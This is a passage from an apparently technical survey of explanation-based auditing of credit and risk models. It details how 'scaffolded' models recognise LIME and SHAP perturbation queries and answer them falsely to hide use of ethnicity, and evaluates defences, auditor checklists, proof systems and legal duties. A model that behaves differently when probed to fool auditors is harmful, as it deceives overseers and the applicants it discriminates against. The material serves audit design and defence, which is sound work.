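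Carmichael and Scheirer also compared the repaired explanations with LIME's and SHAP's explanations of the honest model. The average squared difference per feature was between 0.00 and 0.05, which they describe as near zero. But an average that small can still include large errors on individual features. If a model has ten features and an explanation gives a decoy the 0.5 that race should get, two attributions are each wrong by 0.5, yet the average squared difference is only 0.05.

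### What filtering cannot restore

CAD-Defend removes false answers but does not replace them with true ones. Suppose a lender's model uses ethnicity to decide real applications and income to decide perturbed ones, and the auditor has plenty of real applications of every kind.

| Perturbation | Model's answer | Decision on similar real applicants | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, low income | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
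| Minority, high income | Approve | Refuse | No |
| Majority, low income | Refuse | Approve | No |
| Majority, high income | Approve | Approve | Yes |

In the perturbations that survive, ethnicity and income always change together. A linear surrogate therefore can't show which of them determined the model's outputs, and LIME's ridge regression would divide the credit between them. This would be an improvement, because ethnicity would move from unranked to tied for first, but income would still wrongly receive credit. The repair can do better if the model misclassifies some perturbations as real applicants and applies its real rule to them.

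The results on Communities and Crime fit this account. When the scaffolded model used one decoy, the repair with LIME moved the sensitive feature into second place more often but not into first. The recovery was much stronger when the model used a combination of two decoys, which a linear surrogate can't easily assign importance to. An auditor can check for the problem directly by calculating how closely each suspect feature correlates with the others among the surviving perturbations.

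With SHAP, dropping some of the hybrids also disturbs the subset weights that the regression relies on. The software can still force the attributions to add up to the right total, but they are no longer exact Shapley values.

The number of queries needed depends on the share of answers that pass the threshold. A LIME explanation that normally takes 5,000 queries takes about 10,000 if half the answers pass and 50,000 if a tenth pass. If the threshold is too strict, the process may never finish. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest limiting the number of rounds or lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold lets some suspicious answers back in.

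CAD-Defend can reuse the trusted cases from CAD-Detect, but it works poorly for small groups. If 2% of 600 trusted cases come from an ethnic minority, there are only 12 of them, fewer than the 15 neighbours that KNN-CAD uses. Every perturbation with that ethnicity would then have majority applicants among its neighbours, so the filter would tend to discard truthful answers that depended on ethnicity. The auditor would need to collect more cases from the minority or use fewer neighbours.

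### Giving more weight to nearby cases

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed a version of SHAP that compares the applicant mainly with similar people. Kernel SHAP counts every reference case equally when it fills in absent features. Neighbourhood SHAP gives reference case $k$ a weight $d_k$ that shrinks as its values for the absent features move away from the applicant's:

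$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_k d_k\,f\bigl(x_S,\,r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k d_k},\qquad d_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},\,r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Mixing the applicant's values with similar values from someone else is less likely to produce an impossible combination.

In their opening example, a model outputs 8 if its first feature is above zero and −4 if it isn't, with the second feature fixed at 2. One would expect the first feature to matter more when its value is close to zero than when it is far away. LIME and SHAP gave it an attribution of the same size at any distance from zero, while Neighbourhood SHAP's attribution shrank with distance.

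Neighbourhood SHAP submits the same hybrids as Kernel SHAP but gives less weight to the answers about distant ones. Changing the bandwidth changes only the weights, so it needs no new queries. But the explanation may rest on a handful of reference cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing a bandwidth at which the nearest 25% of cases carry no more than 75% of the weight, and plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths.

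They report that explanations became more robust to scaffolded models as the bandwidth narrowed. Carmichael and Scheirer agree that the method mitigates the problem, but say it is unclear how its explanations compare in quality with those of ordinary SHAP.

In a discrimination audit, a narrow bandwidth can push ethnicity's attribution towards zero. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the reference data and the auditor standardises the features. The two ethnic groups are then 3.3 units apart. With a bandwidth of 1, whenever ethnicity is absent, a reference case from the other group gets at most about 0.000015 times the weight of an otherwise identical case from the applicant's own group. This weighting recreates the skewed reference data described earlier. Leaving ethnicity out of the distance measure should prevent this, but some hybrids will be less realistic.

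Other explainers try to generate realistic perturbations from the start. CLIME (Shrotri and colleagues, 2022) is a version of LIME that follows constraints written by experts, such as a rule that nobody's credit history can be longer than their adult life. EMaP (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2022) perturbs inputs along orthogonal directions of the surface on which the data lie, so that the perturbed sample keeps more of the data's shape. Carmichael and Scheirer say both mitigate the effect of scaffolding, but they give no figures. They note that CLIME works only on discrete data and needs someone to write the constraints. It is harder to write constraints that rule out unlikely combinations than ones that rule out impossible combinations.

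Conditional Shapley methods such as SHAPR have the same aim, but with ten features they may need 1,022 conditional distributions for each applicant. Rawal and colleagues object in *Rule of Thumb* that estimating how all the features vary together is harder than learning the model's decisions. SHAPR's large errors on models with known answers lend some support to this objection.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

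SHLIME, which Chauhan and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies LIME's value for each feature by SHAP's. They had noticed that the two explainers fail differently as a scaffolded model gets better at recognising perturbations. They measured this ability with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition. LIME held up until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP's explanations deteriorated gradually from about 0.5.

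On COMPAS, SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined slowly. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison, because the scaffolded models were built to mislead LIME or SHAP and nobody had built one to mislead SHLIME. They also didn't test how well SHLIME explains ordinary models.

Multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores can help when only one of the two explainers is wrong. Suppose LIME scores race 0.02 and a decoy feature 0.5, while SHAP scores race 0.5 and the decoy 0.01. The products are 0.01 for race and 0.005 for the decoy, so race ranks first. However, if LIME scores race exactly zero, the product is zero regardless of the SHAP score.

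The product also doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against approval, which an applicant would want to know. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative. If LIME gives missed payments −0.4 and SHAP gives them −0.3, both scores mean that missed payments counted against approval, yet the product is +0.12. The products don't obey the sum rule either. At most, an auditor could use their sizes as a rough ranking.

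### Explaining the decisions already on record

*Rule of Thumb* avoids perturbations altogether. Its method needs a record of real cases and the model's decisions on them, and it fits one additive model to the whole record. If $C(x)$ is the model's decision on case $x$ and $J$ is any subset of the features, it looks for functions $f_j$ such that

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Bigr)\quad\text{for every } J.$$

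The constant $G$ is the best guess with no information about the applicant, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability when the decision is yes or no. During training, the software hides features at random, so the fitted model has to predict from partial information. The importance of an applicant's income, $f_j(x_j)$, is therefore roughly how much one's prediction of the lender's decision should change after learning that income.

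In six of the ten tests on scaffolded models, the method ranked the sensitive feature first every time. In the other four, all on the Communities and Crime dataset, it sometimes ranked another feature first, but never a decoy. This may be because many facts about a community are closely associated with its racial make-up.

The method also works without query access. On The Markup's Amazon listings, it ranked being an Amazon brand as the most important feature and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues say that explanations of stand-in models had missed the importance of "sold by Amazon". That seems overstated, since two of their own stand-ins, both logistic regressions, gave that feature the second-largest coefficient.

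Speed is a clearer advantage. On predictions about Indian court appeals, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case. The explanations also agreed slightly better than SHAP's with passages that law students had marked as important (0.77 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). Rawal and colleagues rightly caution that closer agreement with the students does not necessarily mean the explanations are better.

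The additive form can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a lender refuses young women and older men and approves everyone else, and the four groups are equally common. Knowing only an applicant's sex, or only their age, doesn't help to predict the decision, so the method gives both features zero. For a refused applicant, SHAP would give each feature 0.25 towards refusal. The auditor can detect this failure by checking how well the additive model predicts decisions it wasn't trained on. In this example it would do no better than guessing, but in a test on photographs of cats and dogs labelled by GPT-4o-mini, it predicted 97.6% of held-out labels. AXE is a less independent check, because it also gives higher scores to explanations that name predictive features.

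### Credit for features the model never uses

The standard objection to realistic sampling is that it can credit a feature the model ignores. To show how widely this applies, the table gives each method's attributions for the two-feature example, calculated from its formula. In this example, A and B are always equal in real data, the model outputs A, and the case being explained is (1,1). Neighbourhood SHAP has a bandwidth of 1, and Rule of Thumb uses its linear form and hides each feature half the time.

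| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Rule of Thumb | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Rule of Thumb's figures add up to 0.67 instead of 0.5 because the same figures have to work as well as possible whether one feature is known or both are.

The result for Neighbourhood SHAP is more surprising, since Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer it as a way to stay near real data without this side effect. The result arises because the formula measures distance only on the absent features. When both features are absent, the reference case (0,0) differs from the applicant in both and gets a weight of 0.14. When B is known, it differs in only one absent feature and gets 0.37. Adding B to the known features therefore changes the weighted average even though the model doesn't use B. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help.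 At 0.5, A gets 0.0092 and B gets −0.0088. Weighting each reference case once, by its distance on all the features, would remove the fault in this example and give A 0.12 and B 0. This is equivalent to running ordinary SHAP on weighted reference data.

*Rule of Thumb* even assigns importance to features that the model never received. In one test, Rawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to screen summaries of résumés, then added each candidate's race, gender and politics only to the data used for the explanation. All three had negligible importance, but a large importance would have shown only that a feature was associated with the decisions, not that the model had received it.

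The objection is weaker if the auditor uses these methods only as a warning. Kernel SHAP may miss discrimination by a scaffolded model, while a realistic explainer may flag a model that does not discriminate, which the auditor can then investigate further. If ethnicity and postcode don't match for 5% of 2,000 applicants, the auditor can check which of the two the decisions follow in those 100 real cases. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity and compare the decisions, using a postcode where both groups live so that both applications are realistic. If the two features always match, no realistic input can separate their effects, and the auditor would have to ask the lender what the model takes as input.

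### Owners who know the defence

None of these studies tests a repair against a model owner who knows about it and adapts. CAD-Defend, Rule of Thumb and SHLIME were tested on scaffolded models like those Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer proposed mixing the queries of different applicants but did not test this experimentally.

A model owner who knows which explanation method will be used would probably have to give up more of the discrimination to fool some methods than others. To mislead an explainer that relies on realistic inputs, the model has to answer those inputs falsely, and some of them will be indistinguishable from real applications, so hiding discrimination would mean discriminating less. This advantage is strongest for Rule of Thumb, which uses only real decisions, provided that the record is complete. A lender that supplies the record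 can leave out the decisions that would reveal discrimination, so an auditor should try to collect decisions from applicants or another independent source.

| Method | Data needed | Queries needed | What it preserves | Tests on scaffolded models | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Defend | Trusted real cases and the model's decisions on them | More than LIME or SHAP alone, depending on how many answers it discards | The usual form of a LIME or SHAP explanation | Original designs, three datasets | Surviving answers may not separate the true reason from the false one |
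| Neighbourhood SHAP | Reference data and a distance measure | As many as Kernel SHAP, with none extra for a new bandwidth | The sum rule, relative to similar cases | Original design | A narrow bandwidth can hide ethnicity or credit an unused feature |
| CLIME | Discrete data and expert constraints | New perturbations for each case | LIME's local surrogate | Original design | Constraints may allow unlikely combinations |
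| EMaP | Real cases that show the shape of the data | New perturbations for each case | More of the data's shape | Original design | Depends on how well the sample represents the data |
| Conditional Shapley values | Enough real cases to estimate how features depend on one another | Hybrids for each case, as in Kernel SHAP | The sum rule | None described here | Credits features the model ignores, and estimation can go badly wrong |
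| SHLIME | The same as LIME and SHAP | Those of both explainers | A rough ranking, without signs or the sum rule | Original designs, COMPAS only | Fails if either explainer gives the hidden feature zero |
| Rule of Thumb | A representative record of decisions | None | Signed importances for each case | Original designs, ten tests | Misses some interactions and measures prediction, not use |

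## Judging an audit that relies on explanations

Most people who depend on an audit never run LIME or SHAP themselves. A regulator, a bank's board or a journalist receives a finished report and has to decide how much of it to believe. Suppose the lender hires consultants, who use SHAP to explain 500 refusals and find that ethnicity is never among the five features with the largest attributions. They conclude that "the model does not use ethnicity".

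### Five questions for the report

A reader can test that conclusion by asking, in this order:

1. Who chose the cases and the reference data?
2. Is the audited model the one that decides real applications?
3. Which explainer did the auditors use, with what settings and on which inputs?
4. Did they check real decisions?
5. What result would have counted as failure?

For this report, the lender chose both the cases and the reference data. Suppose one applicant in ten belongs to an ethnic minority. A random sample of 500 refusals should then include about 50 minority applicants, or more if the lender refuses them more often. The consultants' list has 12, which would almost never happen by chance. The reader should ask for a new sample that the auditors draw themselves, with separate results for each group. The reference data need the same scrutiny, because a skewed sample can hide a feature's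 influence in the SHAP results.

The second question matters because the lender gave the consultants a copy of the model in March and retrained the model in May. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues point out in *ExpProof* (2025) that a company with a secret model can use one version for predictions and another for explanations, or change the model after the audit. To check, the consultants could collect recent decision letters from 300 applicants and submit the same applications to their copy. If all 300 decisions match, they can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than 1% of applicants. But if only 30 of the letters came from minority applicants, the limit for that group is about 10%, so the consultants should collect more letters from minority applicants.

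The report describes the settings only as "SHAP, default settings". Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for such reports, meant to make attributions reproducible and interpretable. Its items include which output the auditors explained, how they treated absent features, how many samples and which random seeds they used, and whether they cut or rescaled the attributions for display. The checklist doesn't cover who chose the reference data or whether the model is in use, so a report could satisfy all ten items and still mislead.

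Asking about the inputs shows that SHAP could not have listed ethnicity, whatever the lender did, because the lender's model has no ethnicity column. The audit needs to establish whether another input, such as postcode, stands in for ethnicity.

The consultants did not look at real decisions, although that is the first of Popoola and Sheppard's six steps for an audit. Suppose new auditors obtain 2,000 recent decisions and find that the lender approved 72% of 1,800 majority applicants but only 54% of 200 minority applicants. With samples of this size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 25 percentage points. This doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income and debt. The auditors compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and missed payments, and a gap of 9 points remains. They then resubmit the 92 refused minority applications with postcodes from areas where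 few minority applicants live, and 17 are approved.

The consultants' conclusion was literally true, but a board that took it as a finding of equal treatment would have been misled.

The auditors also didn't say in the report what result would have counted as failure, and no result could have, because ethnicity was missing from the inputs. As with scores for explainers, auditors should choose the measure and the threshold in advance, because the standard measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 90% of majority applicants and 80% of minority applicants would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. The model satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but not statistical parity, because the groups' approval rates differ by ten percentage points.

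The auditors should also show that their procedure can detect a bad model. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. Researchers plant a known shortcut in the data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explainer ranks it near the top. The lender's auditors could train a stand-in model that deliberately penalises certain postcodes. If their procedure also clears that model, its result for the real one should not reassure anyone.

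### What explanations alone cannot establish

A charity that collects letters from refused applicants might have only the lender's decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that these may not be enough even to check whether the explanations match the model.

In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. The explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on at least a share $\gamma$ of the real cases in the region. The auditor sees $n$ random cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and estimates what share of explanations are bad. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region, and let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two error tolerances, one for the threshold $\gamma$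 and one for the estimated share. For any auditing procedure, there is some model and some explainer for which the estimate is outside the tolerances at least a third of the time whenever

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the number of cases needed therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

An auditor can check a rule only against other real cases in the region it covers. If that region contains one applicant in a million, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 other applicants falls inside it. In that case, the rule could be made up and nobody would have a case that contradicted it.

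The theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is below ⅓, that both tolerances are below 1/48, and that $\lambda$ is smaller than the square of the tolerance for the estimated share. It also assumes, roughly, that at least one feature varies continuously, so it does not cover tables with only categorical features. It is a worst-case result, so some models and explainers may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, which confirms that the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

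The size of the regions in practice is less certain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle one a different label. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 16 features, that is at most one case in 14 million. The example is artificial, and they argue that the regions are tiny for real images but do not measure them. They think that Anchors, a method that looks for a simple rule covering as many cases as possible, can be audited on tabular data with few features.

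The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP gives neither a region nor a rule. This is hardly an advantage, since the charity then has no prediction about the next applicant that it can check. Passing the test would not be enough to justify trust either, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead in some other way.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model, though they leave open what kind. An auditor who could query the model would not have to wait for real cases. The auditor could invent 1,000 applicants inside a region and estimate the rule's error rate there to within about three percentage points, however small the region is. But the invented applicants would have to be realistic, and a scaffolded model might treat them differently from real ones.

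In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. A complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the company can vary the explainer, the settings, the reference data or the model until it gets an explanation that suits it.

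They illustrate this on small public datasets. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On German Credit, every applicant had more than 100 possible explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. The SHAP comparisons cover only individual cases, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

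Bordt and colleagues' advice seems right for explanations that the company supplies. It applies less well to an auditor who runs SHAP independently to decide what to test next. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble an explainer, and their concern is who designs the tests.

### What other evidence would show

The alternatives differ in what they prove and in how much the lender has to disclose.

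| Evidence | Access needed | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Real decisions and each applicant's group | The groups fare similarly on the chosen measure | How the model reaches its decisions |
| Paired queries | Query access | Changing one feature rarely changes the decision | Substitutes for that feature, and models that recognise tests |
| Interpretable model | The complete rule | Exactly how each input counts | Whether an input stands in for ethnicity |
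| Inspection | Code, parameters and training data | No suspicious inputs or special rules in plain view | What a large network has learned |
| Cryptographic proof | A public commitment and the lender's cooperation | A fixed model and a stated procedure produced the explanation | Whether the model is fair or the explanation has fidelity |

Outcome tests are the most direct, since discrimination in lending is about who gets loans. They require no knowledge of the model, and scaffolding doesn't affect their results if the record of decisions is complete. But measures that depend on repayment are harder to compute, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of a model that approves two otherwise identical applicants but counts debt more heavily against one because of that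 applicant's group.

An interpretable model, such as a short scorecard, removes the need for a post hoc explainer. If the lender had used one, the consultants could have read off the points for each postcode, but they would still have needed data on where minority applicants live. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties had opposing interests. The lender must also agree to use such a model, and an outside auditor usually cannot require it.

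Inspection can find things that queries miss. With the source code, an auditor might discover a rule that treats impossible applications differently, or confirm that the lender ran SHAP correctly. With the training data, the auditor could retrain the model under different settings and see whether the explanations change. But as Bordt and colleagues note, it would be hard to argue that a lender's choice of settings was wrong if the model predicted well.

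Cryptographic proof is the newest of these options. In ExpProof, the lender publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each applicant, the lender returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check the calculation without seeing the parameters. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to the choice of perturbations, so the lender can't pick ones that suit it. To save time, the proof verifies that the reported coefficients are close to the best possible ones instead of repeating LIME's fitting procedure.

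Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features. For their neural networks, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and each explanation used 300 perturbations, not the 5,000 LIME often uses. The networks also lost about one percentage point of accuracy because the cryptographic software required rounded parameters.

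They also adapted a remedy for applicants so far from any cut-off that all of LIME's samples are refused and its explanation gives no reasons. The method moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. This raised the time to generate a proof from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

The proof would answer the second of the five questions and part of the third, provided every real decision came with one. It would not guarantee that the explanation was true because, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, a lender could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations and then prove that it had calculated them correctly. Ruling this out would require proving how the lender trained the model, which they leave to other work.

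### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives an applicant in the EU some legal right to information. Bordt and colleagues set out the relevant provisions. When an automated system makes decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 allows such decisions to be fully automated only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which lacks the binding force of the articles.

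In 2022, Bordt and colleagues considered it unsettled how much explanation these provisions require, and they expected the Court of Justice of the EU to decide. The AI Act was still a draft then. Anyone judging a lender's duties today should consult later rulings and the official text of the Act as adopted in 2024, including any changes to its start dates, rather than commentary on the draft.

A lender could meet a duty to inform applicants without treating them equally. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that one explanation is enough to build trust. People come to trust an expert's reasons by testing them over repeated dealings, but a refused applicant may get only one explanation and have no way to test it.

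### When nobody has a reason to mislead

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the parties' interests conflict. They consider post hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, and for systems such as a skin-cancer detector whose makers work closely with the doctors who use it.

A developer debugging the newsgroup classifier might see LIME put weight on "Posting". The developer can then delete the message headers, retrain the classifier and measure the effect. If LIME was wrong, the developer has only lost some time, whereas an auditor misled by an explanation could clear a discriminatory model.

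*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a philosophical case for using such explanations in science. Critics object that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model, and that any simpler one must be partly false. Oh replies that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and that an approximation can support knowledge if its users state its limits and test what it suggests. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". Oh also argues that knowledge comes from combining the explanation with expertise and experiment, which the paper calls "mediated understanding".

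Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. Attribution methods showed that the best model relied more on nerve structures and two less-studied kinds of cell than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then measured these distances and found a significant association with diabetes after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

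This is a convincing use of explanations, largely because the tissue measurements provided the evidence. Oh's defence depends on researchers having access to the model, and it excludes proprietary systems like the lender's. Oh acknowledges that the defence rests mainly on one case study and gives no measure of how much simplification is too much.

Even honest researchers can mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. Bordt and colleagues imagine an explainer that attributes a disease to a patient's age when the real cause is smoking, which the data do not record.

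An auditor can use SHAP to decide what to measure next, as Klein and colleagues did with their explanations. If the lender's new auditors had run SHAP on a sample of their own and found that postcode ranked near the top, they would have known which field to change in the 92 refused applications.
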